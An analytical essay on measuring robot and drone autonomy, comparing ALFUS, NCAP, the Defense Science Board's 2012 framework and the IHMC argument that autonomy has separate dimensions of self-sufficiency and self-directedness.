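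Bomb-disposal experts scored 0.72 when they drove the robot with a joystick and 0.84 when they chose targets on a map and let it drive itself. Nuclear engineers, who had less experience with robots, improved only from 0.62 to 0.65. A laboratory can use a result like this to decide which controls to give which operators. An autonomy level for the robot would not have shown this difference between the groups.

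### Scores tied to one mission

ALFUS may also have been little used because its score describes how a machine performed in one situation and may not apply to the next. Durst and colleagues contrasted their own measure with measures calculated after a single run through a given scenario.

Two of the vehicles from 2007 illustrate the problem. The Houston bus used steering software developed for NavLab 5, but it could also control its own throttle and brakes, and its designers intended it for dedicated lanes without ordinary traffic. It scored 10 for human independence and 3 for environmental complexity, compared with 6 and 7 for NavLab 5. The scores describe each vehicle reasonably well in its own setting, but a buyer could not use them to predict how the bus would perform on NavLab 5's highways.

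This objection is weaker against the framework than against the way people might use its scores. ALFUS was supposed to take context into account, so its scores should change when the context does. The group also wanted to use the axes to judge the risk of a mission in advance, which would work if evaluators had tested the machine in similar conditions. But evaluators had no agreed way to decide when conditions were similar enough, so in practice the safest course was to test again.

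### Future Combat Systems and the move to SAE

ALFUS lost its one obvious customer in 2009, when the Pentagon cancelled the Army's Future Combat Systems program. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I* (Huang, 2004) called the program the framework's first client, and the program's lead contractors joined the workshops in 2004.

ALFUS was already in trouble by December 2007, well before the cancellation. The claim that it failed because it lost its customer is an inference from the dates. The Army's funding also seems to have been limited. The Army Research Laboratory paid part of the costs early on, while NIST and the Department of Homeland Security were the main sponsors.

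The contractors had not fully adopted three-axis scoring either. They presented the group with five levels of autonomy: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. A machine moves up this scale as it takes over sensing, planning and other functions from people. Huang and colleagues considered the scale consistent with ALFUS, and it does fit the human-independence axis. But it is one-dimensional, much like the scales that the three axes were supposed to improve on.

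According to Huang's slides, the group joined SAE, an engineering standards organization, in January 2008 as a committee on performance measures for unmanned systems. The effect of the move is not well documented. It may have drawn attention away from the scoring method, or given the group a better route to industry, which pays attention to SAE standards. Huang also records that the group's terminology reached a second version, which fits the general pattern of the terms staying in use longer than the scores.

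Interest in simpler levels continued at NIST. Bostelman and Messina's *A-UGV Capabilities*, co-written by one of the editors of ALFUS, recommended autonomy levels for industrial ground vehicles, partly because it was unclear what such levels meant to manufacturers and users. The Defense Science Board did not advise abandoning levels until 2012, so its advice cannot explain why ALFUS struggled in its first years.

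### Durst and Gray's alternative

*Autonomy levels*, on roboticlab.eu, lists objections to ALFUS that apparently come from a 2014 report in which the Army researchers Phillip Durst and Wendell Gray reviewed measures of autonomy. ALFUS gives evaluators no tools for breaking down tasks in a standard way, for testing every possible mission and subtask, or for combining the metrics into a final level. It does not deal with subtasks that count toward more than one metric. Because the scoring scales are not standardized, competing companies could judge their robots by different criteria.

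Most of these objections match problems that NIST had already admitted. The point about companies adds that a manufacturer has an incentive to choose generous scales. A rough score is good enough for a research group's own use, but not for an Army buyer comparing two bids.

Durst, Gray and Trentini (2011) had already proposed a way to avoid testing every mission. Their paper, *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level*, introduced the Non-Contextual Autonomy Potential (NCAP) for ground vehicles. Evaluators start from a general model of an autonomous vehicle's architecture and test each part, using component tests and tests made during development. They then combine the results into a single number on a scale from fully non-autonomous to fully autonomous. *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level* (Durst, Gray and Trentini, 2013) applied the approach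 to unmanned systems in general.

Evaluators using NCAP might measure, for example, how reliably a robot detects obstacles and how well it plans a route. They can run these tests before the robot goes on a mission and don't need to repeat them when the mission changes. They can therefore use NCAP to predict what the robot could do, whereas an ALFUS evaluation describes what it has already done.

NCAP's drawback is that it leaves out the mission and the environment, so a robot with excellent cameras gets the same score whether it is going into an open field or a smoke-filled tunnel. NCAP also separates autonomy from success. According to roboticlab.eu, a robot that works without help has the same autonomy level whether it succeeds or fails its mission completely. This is a sensible use of "autonomy", but someone choosing a robot for a job mostly wants to know which one will succeed.

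NCAP did get some use. *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) applied it to seven small drones. As the title suggests, researchers were still working out how to combine the scores ten years after Durst and Gray introduced the measure. Leaving out the mission and environment makes testing much cheaper, but evaluators still have to decide how much a good camera should make up for a poor route planner.

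In 2014, Durst, Gray and several colleagues brought the mission back into the assessment with the Mission Performance Potential, which predicts the best performance a machine could achieve on a particular mission at a particular level of autonomy. They calculated it for a drone tracking a target and compared the prediction with field tests. The measure allows for a machine doing worse on some tasks when it has more autonomy, so a buyer could not simply choose the machine with the highest level.

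## Why did the Defense Science Board recommend abandoning levels?

While Army researchers were working on better measures of autonomy, the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop trying to define levels of it. The Board wanted the military to use more autonomy and thought levels were hindering this.

The study began in March 2010 with a memo from the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, the official in charge of buying weapons. The Under Secretary expected "unprecedented, perhaps unimagined, degrees of autonomy" in military systems, and told the Board to form a task force to look for more aggressive ways to use it. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of Draper Laboratory led the 12-member task force. The other members included university researchers, retired generals, a retired admiral, and employees of Lockheed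 Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. These companies stood to gain from more spending on autonomy, though less clearly from dropping levels.

The task force finished gathering information in October 2011, and the Board released the report in July 2012. The task force found that the military was neglecting technology that already worked, such as automatic takeoff and landing, path planning, and software that brings a drone home when it loses contact with its operator. It blamed poor design, badly coordinated research, and the rush to get unmanned systems to Iraq and Afghanistan. Operators often learned to use the machines in combat, and many did not trust them to work as intended.

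### Two versions of the advice

The Board worded its advice on levels in two ways. Early in its executive summary, it told the Department of Defense to "abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy." A little later, it told the department to abandon "the use of" levels and replace them with a new framework. Its technical chapter gave the narrower advice to abandon efforts to define levels, as did Murphy and Shields (2012) in their briefing slides, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*.

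A program office that already uses the ten levels from the Pentagon's 2005 roadmap could follow the narrow advice by keeping its scale and no longer arguing about what each level means. To follow the broad advice, it would have to remove the levels from its plans.

Some of the Board's reasons support only the narrow version. The task force saw the armed services, and even groups within the same service, spend a lot of time and money on competing definitions of autonomy, which confused developers, buyers, operators and commanders. This is a good reason to end the debate, but the Pentagon could also have done that by requiring everyone to use one set of levels. The broad version needs the stronger argument that levels mislead people even when everyone agrees on the definitions.

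The advice was even milder in the two letters at the front of the report. Both list embracing the new framework as a recommendation, but neither lists abandoning levels. The co-chairs' letter does call studies of levels counterproductive, but the letter from the head of the Board does not mention the task force's objection to levels.

### Several levels at once

The Board's most direct argument is that a machine performs many functions at the same time, and the division of work between people and computers may differ for each one. A system can therefore be at more than one level at once.

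Imagine a drone that has to find a stolen truck. The table gives each of its functions a level on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale:

| Function | Takeoff | Search | Radio link lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Choosing the route | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Pointing the camera | Not in use | 1 | Not in use |
| Picking out trucks in the video | Not in use | 3 | Not in use |

During the search, the drone steers itself and reports its position (level 7). It proposes route changes but waits for approval (level 5). An operator points the camera by hand (level 1), while software narrows hundreds of vehicles down to a few likely trucks (level 3).

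None of these numbers describes the whole drone. Level 7 would suggest that it acts first and informs people afterward, while level 1 would suggest that it is an ordinary remote-controlled aircraft. The average is 4, the level at which a computer recommends a single option, but none of the four functions works that way.

The level of autonomy also changes between phases of a mission. A pilot takes off by hand, but if the radio link fails, the drone has to steer and navigate home on its own because nobody can approve or veto its actions. The Board concluded that designers should expect the division of work to vary with the phase of the mission and the echelon, the level of command at which people make a decision.

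This is a strong argument against giving a whole aircraft one level for a whole mission, as the Pentagon did when it judged that Global Hawk had almost reached level 3, but a much weaker one against giving each function its own level. The table above does this and describes the drone fairly well. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had proposed separate levels for four stages of work 12 years earlier, and designers of systems with adjustable autonomy already let levels change during a task.

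The Board did not name the studies of levels it reviewed, so readers cannot check whether those studies treated a vehicle as having one level throughout. It did not discuss the four-stage model, and its bibliography lists neither the 2000 paper nor ALFUS. An ALFUS evaluator scores each subtask separately, so the Board's argument would apply mainly to the last steps, when the evaluator averages the scores.

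### Did planners misread Sheridan?

The Board thought much of the trouble came from a misunderstanding of Sheridan's early work. In its account, Sheridan created the levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine interact at a given moment in a mission, but later planners took them as stages of technical development. The planners came to believe that autonomy means handing a complete task to a computer, that a vehicle operates at a single level, and that each level is harder to reach than the one below.

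The last of these beliefs matters most for a roadmap, and it is wrong. Moving up the ten-level scale gives people less say in a decision, which may or may not require better technology. A land mine, for example, is at level 10 because it decides and acts alone, but it is far simpler to build than a drone that proposes a route, shows it to an operator and waits for an answer.

The original table supports the Board's reading, since Sheridan and Verplank limited it to one step in making a decision. The Board did not mention this limit, and it cited Sheridan's 1992 book instead of the 1978 report.

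The Board also wrote that Sheridan did the early work for NASA, which is at best incomplete. According to a report on an undersea robot arm (Naval Ocean Systems Center, 2026), the Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's research at MIT on supervisory control of undersea machines. The source of the funding does not affect the argument.

A more serious problem is that the planners may not have been drawing on Sheridan's work, since the levels in the Pentagon's 2005 roadmap measure something different from Sheridan's. The Board hedged, writing that most of the efforts it criticized "appear to rely on popularizations" of that work, but it gave no examples. Its criticism of how planners used levels was better supported, because the roadmap did treat them as milestones, whatever their source.

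### From roadmaps to extra staff

According to the Board, roadmaps based on levels also lead to worse machines. In its view, developers build the functions that a roadmap lists for reaching a given level and pay less attention to things that aren't listed, such as a display that shows operators what the machine is doing and why. The resulting design is "brittle", meaning it works well in the conditions its designers expected and badly in others. When conditions change, the military has to add people to fill the gaps.

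The Board's discussion of staffing shows how this could happen. An air traffic controller manages many aircraft, but each has a pilot on board who deals with emergencies. Some planners hoped that one person could manage many drones in the same way, even though a drone operator is expected to be the pilot of every drone. If one develops a fault, the operator has to switch from watching dots on a screen to taking over an aircraft in an unknown condition. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had shown that one person could control four unmanned combat aircraft when everything went as normal, but it had not explored what would happen if an aircraft failed or the situation suddenly changed.

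This account convincingly explains why a drone might need more staff than planners expect, but it does not show that levels were the cause. The Board did not trace any particular failure to a scale of autonomy, and it also offered other explanations. Many drones were still prototypes when they went to war, and troops used them in ways no one had planned. Their designers had concentrated on the aircraft and the control station, and gave "only limited attention" to autonomy. A scale of autonomy can hardly have misled designers who gave the subject so little thought. Levels may still have harmed later programs, but the staffing problems of the early drones are poor evidence for that.

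The Board also objected to how levels look to commanders. A scale that ends in full independence can suggest that engineers are trying to build machines that nobody controls. The Board said that people supervise every military system to some degree, and that there are no fully autonomous systems "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers." A soldier on patrol makes many decisions alone but still follows orders, works within limits and reports to a commander.

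This complaint fits the Board's assignment closely, because commanders who fear level 10 might also refuse harmless functions such as automatic landing. However, the Board presented no survey of commanders. It also acknowledged that the word "autonomy" by itself makes people imagine computers taking uncontrolled action, and that word would remain even if the levels were removed.

### A continuum is still a line

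The Board rejected levels more clearly than it rejected the idea of a single dimension. It described the autonomy of a system as "a continuum" from complete human control of all decisions to a computer performing many functions with only high-level human supervision. A continuum has no steps, so it avoids disputes about where level 5 ends and level 6 begins. But it is still one-dimensional, which implies that any two systems can be ranked by their autonomy.

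The argument about simultaneous functions, like the four-stage model, implies that some machines cannot be ranked against each other. To rank them by counting the functions each performs, someone would have to decide whether steering counts as one function or several, and whether it matters as much as analyzing images. The ALFUS group had the same difficulties with subtasks and weights.

More charitably, the Board may have meant that each function has its own continuum, so a system has many positions instead of one. This fits what the Board went on to say, that some functions may need a person while the computer handles others at the same time. If so, the Board's view was close to the four-stage model without the numbers.

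The Board itself kept using the language of levels. Its chapter on buying and testing said that testers would need new methods "as the level of autonomy increases." Its overview of space systems described degrees of autonomy ranging "from limited to full autonomy", although the Board insisted elsewhere that full autonomy does not exist. An appendix repeats most of the passage on space systems but refers to "specific cognitive functions" instead of degrees, apparently because someone corrected only one of the two copies.

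These slips are understandable, because testing is harder when software makes more of the decisions, and "level of autonomy" is a convenient way to say so. Such casual phrases probably do little harm compared with a procurement plan that requires level 6 by a certain year.

### Three views of a design

The Board proposed replacing levels with an "autonomous systems reference framework." Designers who use it must decide explicitly which mental work, such as planning or recognizing a target, to assign to people and which to computers. They then examine the design from three points of view.

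One view, the "cognitive echelon," sorts the work by who is responsible for it. Pilots and sensor operators control a vehicle's movement, sensors and communications. Team leaders plan missions and coordinate several vehicles. Mission commanders and their staff assess the whole situation and prepare for things going wrong. At each echelon, a person or a computer can perform a function, or they can share it.

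The Board used this view to find where the military was missing opportunities to use autonomy. Most autonomy was in the vehicles, where it helped with tasks like following a route. Commanders' staff still worked largely by hand when they assigned dozens of aircraft, each with several possible sensors and weapons, to dozens of targets. Planning software is good at this kind of problem. Rating each aircraft's level of autonomy would not have revealed this opportunity, because the staff do this work at headquarters.

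The mission timeline view divides a mission into a beginning, a middle and an end. Before takeoff, software might plan a route and set limits on what the drone may do by itself. During the flight, it might detect that part of the plan is out of date. At the end, it might land the aircraft and sort the data. Developers had put most of their effort into the middle of missions that go as planned, so the Board saw room for improvement at the beginning and end, and in handling surprises.

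The last view covers five trade-offs. The Board compared autonomy to a balloon. Autonomy can expand what a system can do, but neglecting any of the trade-offs can limit the expansion or pop the balloon.

| Trade-off | What designers have to balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best performance in expected conditions, and the ability to adapt to others | The system becomes brittle |
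| Plans | Following a plan efficiently, and checking thoroughly that it still makes sense | The system gets stuck with the wrong plan |
| Impact | Concentrating decisions and action in one unit, and spreading them across several | Coordination costs too much |
| Perspectives | Close-up views, and views of the wider situation | People get too much data and decide slowly |
| Responsibility | Short-term goals, and long-term goals | Collaboration breaks down |

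The Board appears to have mixed up two of the trade-offs, "impact" and "perspectives". When it first lists them, it defines "impact" as seeing both distant and local information, and "perspectives" as concentrating action in one unit or distributing it across several. Its table and longer discussion both reverse these definitions, which fits the ordinary meanings of the words, so the mistake is probably in the list.

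To see how the views work together, suppose the designers of the truck-hunting drone want software to point the camera. On the ten-level scale, this only moves the camera from level 1 to, say, level 7. On the echelon view, it gives the sensor operator less to do but may send the team leader many more possible trucks to check. On the timeline view, the designers have to decide who controls the camera when a lost radio link comes back in the middle of a search. Under the fitness trade-off, they have to consider that software tuned for daylight may fail at dusk, and under the perspectives trade-off, that a camera locked on one truck may miss a second truck leaving the area. The designers could have thought of all this without the framework, but assigning a level would not have led them to it.

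### Figures from the Predator years

The Board illustrated the trade-offs mostly with Predator, a drone the military used heavily in Iraq and Afghanistan. It cited no sources for the figures in this discussion, and some figures support its point better than others.

To illustrate fitness, the Board described what happened when the military began to use drones more ambitiously. Planners had expected about 20 orbits, each of which keeps a drone over an area. Demand then rose to 85 orbits around the clock, more than the system could handle. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single orbit, also called a combat air patrol. At that rate, 20 orbits would take 3,400 people and 85 would take 14,450.

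The military flew fewer than 85 patrols. The Air Force was operating about 57 and hoped to reach 65 by 2013. The Board did not explain whether the 85 covered the Air Force alone.

These numbers show that drones were popular and needed a lot of staff, but not necessarily that the design was brittle. Even a very adaptable system would need more people to fly four times as many patrols. It would be more relevant to compare the number of people each patrol needed with the number planners had expected, but the Board gave only the first number.

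For perspectives, the Board reported that the growing amount of Predator data had required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. Together, these figures are worrying because they suggest that the military was paying more people to sort data while most potential users on the ground saw little of it. The 5% figure alone is less worrying, since hours of video may show only an empty road, and soldiers are better off without them.

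According to an appendix, each orbit needed 19 analysts at the time, but the Board expected new sensors that watch a wide area at once to require up to 2,000, about 100 times as many. This illustrates the Board's general point that a better machine can create more work for people elsewhere, which a scale that ranks only the aircraft would not measure.

The figure of 19 seems to conflict with the Board's own statement that about a third of the staff supporting Air Force drones worked on sensor data, since a third of 170 is about 57. The two would agree if 19 analysts worked each of three daily shifts, but the Board did not say how it had counted.

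On responsibility, the Board wrote that "30% of the costs" of operating Predator could be reduced if the drone took off and landed by itself. This could mean that total costs would fall by 30%, or that takeoff and landing account for 30% of costs and some of that would be saved. Either way, the proposed remedy was more automation. The Board criticized levels because it wanted the military to choose more carefully what to automate, and it expected that this would often mean automating more.

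The Defense Science Board warned against what it called the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine can take a person's place without changing anyone else's work. If a drone lands itself, the military may need fewer pilots near the runway, but someone has to maintain the landing system, learn when it is likely to fail and be ready to take over.

### What the framework cannot do

A designer cannot use the framework to give a system a score. Suppose the Air Force is choosing between two drones that are alike except that one lands itself and the other has software that lets it operate with ten fewer analysts. Buyers using the framework would look at both features and their side effects, but they would have no rule for deciding which drone is better, or even which is more autonomous.

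The Board would probably have said that the second question is not worth asking. The first is harder to dismiss, because the Board wanted officials to use the framework when deciding whether to approve a program. With the framework, officials could check whether the designers had considered every trade-off, but not whether they had made the right choices.

Part of the problem was that nobody had good ways to measure the trade-offs. The Board wrote that balancing fitness would require a formal measure of brittleness. Murphy and Shields also recommended new methods for quantifying design trade-offs, resilience and the cost of coordination. Without such methods, engineers could disagree about whether a design was balanced or brittle and have no agreed way to settle it. The Board listed warning signs, such as surprising breakdowns and higher training costs than promised, but most appear only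 after the military starts using a system.

The framework was also unfinished and apparently untried. The Board called it a "candidate" and a starting point for further work. It used the framework to sort existing technology and explain past problems, but did not apply all three views to a new system and show that the design improved.

In return, the framework takes much less effort than ALFUS. Murphy and Shields's diagram has roughly a dozen functions across the three echelons, so designers would decide about 36 allocations for a three-phase mission. A full ALFUS evaluation could easily require tens of thousands of scores. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since deciding who should do a job is only the start of a design, and ALFUS evaluators were trying to measure the result.

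Program managers would also need another way to set goals. Instead of asking for a certain level by a certain year, they could ask for a specific capability, such as one operator supervising four drones and recovering safely when one loses its radio link. The Board favored goals of this kind, which describe what people and machines can do together. Testers can check such a goal directly, whereas they always have to interpret a level. However, a capability is specific to a mission, so it would not help anyone compare a drone with an undersea vehicle or track progress in military robotics as a whole.

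Designers could still use levels within the framework. They could divide the work by function, echelon and phase, then rate each allocation from 1 to 10, as in the table for the truck-hunting drone. If everyone accepted the same scale, this would follow the Board's narrow advice to stop debating definitions. It would go against the broad advice to abandon levels, but avoid most of the mistakes the Board described.

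### Links with the other critics

The Board reached some of the same conclusions as the researchers at IHMC, who also thought that levels drew attention to the machine and away from joint work. The two groups did not reach them independently. David Woods, a specialist in human-machine systems at Ohio State University, was one of the 12 members of the task force. In 2013 Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Matthew Johnson raised further objections to levels in an article about myths of autonomous systems.

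Woods was the only author of that article who served on the task force. The Board's list of briefings does not include the other three or anyone else from IHMC. Most of the briefers came from the armed services, military research organizations and companies such as Boeing and General Atomics.

The task force knew the IHMC group's work. Its bibliography lists several papers by Bradshaw and Johnson, including *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, and about 20 works that Woods wrote or edited with others. Woods wrote one of these, on laws of responsible robotics, with Murphy, the task force's co-chair.

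The task force's five trade-offs probably came from *Beyond Simon's Slice* (Hoffman and Woods, 2011), which described five fundamental trade-offs that limit the performance of systems in which people and intelligent machines continually depend on one another. The task force listed the paper in its bibliography but did not credit it when presenting the trade-offs. The two sets match in number and subject, and Woods was a member of the task force.

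The Board's report therefore adds less independent support to the IHMC group's critique than it might seem, but it does show that the critique could persuade people outside the field. The other members included retired commanders and executives of drone manufacturers, and the two co-chairs endorsed every recommendation.

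## Why separate self-sufficiency from self-directedness?

The Defense Science Board wanted to drop levels but still described autonomy as a continuum. A year later, in a short magazine article, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), Woods and three IHMC researchers argued that autonomy has at least two dimensions, which neither levels nor a continuum can capture.

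"The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" alludes to the seven deadly sins because it argues that each myth, like each sin, leads people into others. The first four myths are that autonomy has one dimension, that levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for roadmaps, that autonomy is a component one can add to a machine, and that "autonomous systems" are autonomous. The remaining three are that full autonomy makes collaboration with people unnecessary, that more autonomous machines simply replace or multiply human ability, and that full autonomy is both possible and always desirable. The myth of a single dimension is the most basic for this debate, because if it is false, a single scale cannot describe autonomy properly, however carefully people define its steps.

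### Two meanings of autonomy

In everyday use, "autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency or self-directedness. Bradshaw and colleagues define self-sufficiency as an entity's ability to take care of itself. In French, for example, a person who can live independently is *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as when a country has an autonomous region. Such a region may be largely self-directed without having much self-sufficiency, for example if it runs its own schools but relies on the national government to pay the teachers.

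The distinction predates 2013. Bradshaw and several coauthors drew it in a 2004 chapter on adjustable autonomy, where they separated what a machine is able to do from what it may or must do. Johnson and colleagues used it again in 2011. Their example of self-sufficiency was a Roomba, which vacuums a room without help. Their example for self-directedness was a Mars rover, which is slightly confusing because NASA engineers controlled the rover so tightly that it had very little self-directedness.

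The definition of self-sufficiency also changed slightly. In 2011 it was the degree to which a machine operates without outside help, and in 2013 it was the machine's capability to operate that way. If a rover can drive around rocks by itself but engineers steer it anyway, its self-sufficiency is low by the 2011 definition and high by the 2013 one. Only the later definition keeps self-sufficiency separate from self-directedness, because under the earlier one, taking control away from a machine automatically makes it less self-sufficient.

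Bradshaw and colleagues were less successful at sorting other researchers' definitions into the two senses. They linked self-directedness to Sviatoslav Brainov and Henry Hexmoor, who measured an agent's independence from its physical environment or social group. They linked self-sufficiency to Michael Luck and his colleagues, who defined an autonomous agent as one that generates its own goals. The reverse seems at least as natural, since a machine that doesn't depend on its environment sounds self-sufficient, and one that chooses its own goals sounds self-directed. The two senses are easier to tell apart when people set the goals.

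### Neither implies the other

The case for separating self-sufficiency (capability) from self-directedness (freedom from outside control) is that a machine can have either without the other. A wind-up toy car is free of outside control once it is moving, but it cannot avoid a wall. An airliner that can land itself will never do so if the airline requires its pilots to land by hand.

Johnson and colleagues applied the distinction to a version of level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The machine looks semi-autonomous because level 6 is near the middle of the scale, but it is fully self-sufficient, since it can find the options, choose one and carry it out. They added that it has no self-directedness, because a person directs and initiates its work. That goes a bit too far, since a level 6 machine goes ahead if the person says nothing, which is a kind of freedom. Still, "semi-autonomous"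 poorly describes a machine that can do the entire job but has to give someone the chance to stop it.

These examples show that self-sufficiency and self-directedness can vary separately, but not how often they do. The two may usually rise together, as height and weight do, because people tend to give more freedom to machines that have proved capable. If exceptions were rare, a single scale would leave out very little, so how much the critique matters in practice depends on how common and how serious the exceptions are.

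### A problem in every corner

Bradshaw and colleagues drew a figure with self-sufficiency on the horizontal axis and self-directedness on the vertical axis, and named a problem in each corner:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust | Not well understood |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden | Under-reliance |

A robot that delivers medicine in a hospital could fall into any of these corners. If it cannot find its way and a nurse has to steer it, it is a burden. If it can find its way but has to wait for permission at every door, the hospital relies on it too little. If it roams freely but cannot detect a patient on crutches, the hospital trusts it too much. Even if it is both capable and free, the nurses may not know where it is, why it has stopped or when it will arrive.

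Designers usually add capabilities to relieve the operator, so they start from the burden corner, where the machine has little capability or freedom. The paper advised them to move up the diagonal by adding both together. But a balanced design can still be bad, because both ends of the diagonal are problem corners too.

The example given for under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers. NASA worried about the high cost of failure and did not fully trust the rovers to act on their own, so a large team of engineers micromanaged them. Consistent with this, the NASA researcher Clancey (2009), in *Mars Exploration Rover (MER)*, described the rover Spirit as a "remotely operated vehicle" whose science team lived on Mars time. But a large team is weak evidence of under-reliance, since scientists would still have to decide which rocks to study even if the rover drove itself flawlessly.

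NASA's caution may also have been sensible. Suppose that letting a rover drive itself carried a 1% risk each day of losing it. The chance of still having the rover after 90 days, the planned length of Spirit's mission, would be 0.99^90, or about 40%. Most project managers would probably limit how much such a rover drove itself, even though a rover that succeeds on 99 days out of 100 sounds very capable. To show that NASA relied on its rovers too little, the paper would have to compare what the rovers did with what they could have done at an acceptable risk, and it does not.

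Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argued that designers should often aim for high automation and high human control at the same time. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure by itself, while the user decides what to photograph and can override the settings. The camera would seem to belong near under-reliance on the 2013 figure, since it is capable but has little freedom. Shneiderman's view is compatible with the figure if under-reliance means that people keep a machine from doing something useful, not simply that they remain in charge.

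The article gives no example of over-trust in its discussion of the figure, but it later cites a study of Patriot, a US Army air-defense missile system, when warning that machines can fail disastrously outside the conditions they were designed for. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A separate Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

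This is a good example of over-trust, but it also shows why Patriot's self-directedness is hard to score. The soldiers who fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and officially the decision was theirs. Patriot therefore had more freedom in practice than the rules gave it, and its score would depend on whether an evaluator looked at the rules or at how the crew behaved.

### Two systems that cannot be ranked

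*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of software agents that help run computer services, describes two opposite cases. An investigator agent chooses its own queries to diagnose a fault but has no authority to change anything. A controller can carry out one pre-approved repair but cannot diagnose faults in general.

Suppose each gets a score from 0 to 10 for self-sufficiency, followed by one for self-directedness, over the whole job of finding and fixing faults. The investigator is system A, with (8, 2), and the controller is system B, with (3, 9). The numbers are invented. A is more self-sufficient and B is more self-directed, so neither outranks the other until someone decides how much each dimension counts:

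| Rule for combining the scores | A | B | More "autonomous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both count equally | 5 | 6 | B |
| Self-sufficiency counts for 70% | 6.2 | 4.8 | A |
| Take the lower score | 2 | 3 | B |

If self-sufficiency has a weight of *w* and self-directedness has a weight of 1 − *w*, A scores 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 + 6*w*, and B scores 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 6*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 7/12, or about 58%, and A ranks higher above that. No fact about the two systems determines which side of 58% is correct. An engineer who wants to know how far diagnostic software has progressed would favor a high weight, while a security officer who wants to know what could change the servers overnight would favor a low one. Someone who reads only that A is at level 5 and B at level 6 cannot tell that anyone chose a weight.

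Giving an incapable machine more freedom makes its incapability more dangerous, so a single score that averages self-sufficiency and self-directedness can mislead. If B's self-directedness rises from 9 to 10, every weighted average goes up, even though the likely result is more damage. People often combine unlike qualities without this problem. A car review, for example, can merge safety and fuel economy into one rating if the reviewer publishes the weights, because better fuel economy doesn't make a car's poor brakes more dangerous.

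The gap between the scores is more useful for judging safety than their average. B has six points more freedom than capability, which suggests over-trust, while A has six points less freedom than capability, which suggests under-reliance.

### When one number would nearly be enough

If every designer followed the advice to keep self-sufficiency and self-directedness in balance, machines would have scores like (2, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 8). One score would predict the other, and a single scale would do nearly as well as two. The distinction therefore matters most when designers or operators have got the balance wrong. It also matters while they are trying to get it right, because they need to compare a machine's freedom with its capability.

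A well-balanced machine may not stay balanced, because self-sufficiency depends on the task and the setting. A robot mower might score (8, 8) on a dry lawn. When it rains, its wheels slip and its sensors get muddy, so its self-sufficiency falls to 4, but it still has permission to mow. It has moved to (4, 8), toward over-trust, although no one changed the machine or its instructions. Patriot had a similar problem. The 2005 task force thought largely automatic operation would be necessary under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

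Whether a machine counts as fully autonomous depends as much on the task as on conditions such as the weather. Johnson and colleagues pointed to the cars in DARPA's Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles. The cars that finished the course were fully autonomous at that task, but not at driving to a store and getting groceries. Some that failed could follow a road but not deal with traffic, so they would count as fully autonomous if the task were only to follow an empty road. Almost any machine qualifies if the task is small enough and the environment suits it. A thermostat is self-sufficient and self-directed indoors, but would not be outdoors in Antarctica.

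*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots already in use, calls confusing capability with permission a category error, much as Bradshaw and colleagues would, but it treats capability as fixed and only permission as dependent on context. In its example, a robot that can work autonomously in a warehouse is not thereby authorized to work at the same level in a care home. This is right about permission but doubtful about capability. The robot's hardware and software are the same in both places, but a robot that steers around shelves may not be able to cope with a resident who falls in front of it. A robot that passed its tests in the warehouse therefore needs new tests for the care home, as well as a new permit.

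Unlike the 2013 article, *ARC* includes a procedure for increasing a machine's freedom, which is one way to turn "balance" into a rule. Before a robot can move to a higher level of autonomy, it has to complete more supervised hours, need fewer interventions and have more reliable fallbacks.

The paper calls for a balance appropriate to the demands of the situation, which is more sensible than the equal scores suggested by a 45-degree line. A 6 for capability and a 6 for freedom measure different things, so they don't necessarily match. For a mower with a capability of 6, the right freedom score might be 8 in a fenced field and 2 in a playground. One number would therefore be nearly enough only among machines that face similar demands.

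### Are two dimensions enough?

The figure suggests that two dimensions are not enough. A machine in the upper right corner is highly capable and free to act, yet work can still suffer because people do not understand what it is doing. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) called this problem opacity in an earlier version of the figure, in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, meaning that team members cannot stay sufficiently aware of one another's state and actions. They added that the problem can go beyond missing information, since people must also be able to predict and redirect a machine.

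Two hospital robots could both score (9, 9) on the figure even if only one tells the nurses where it is going. Robots with lower scores can be opaque too, such as a cheap vacuum that gets stuck under a sofa and shows an unexplained red light. Understandability is therefore better seen as a third consideration than as a result of high scores on the other two. The claim that autonomy has "at least" two dimensions leaves room for it, and the proposed remedy was to design for interdependence.

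Robotics researchers have since proposed longer lists of the forms autonomy can take. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, reviewed how their field uses the word "autonomy" and found that researchers rarely go beyond a single measure of how far a robot operates without human intervention. The first of the seven myths, that autonomy has only one dimension, was evidently still common eleven years after the list of myths appeared. They propose six forms of autonomy. Operational, intentional and shared autonomy concern what people and the robot do while it is running, non-deterministic autonomy concerns human involvement beforehand, and cognitive and physical autonomy concern how the robot expresses its autonomy.

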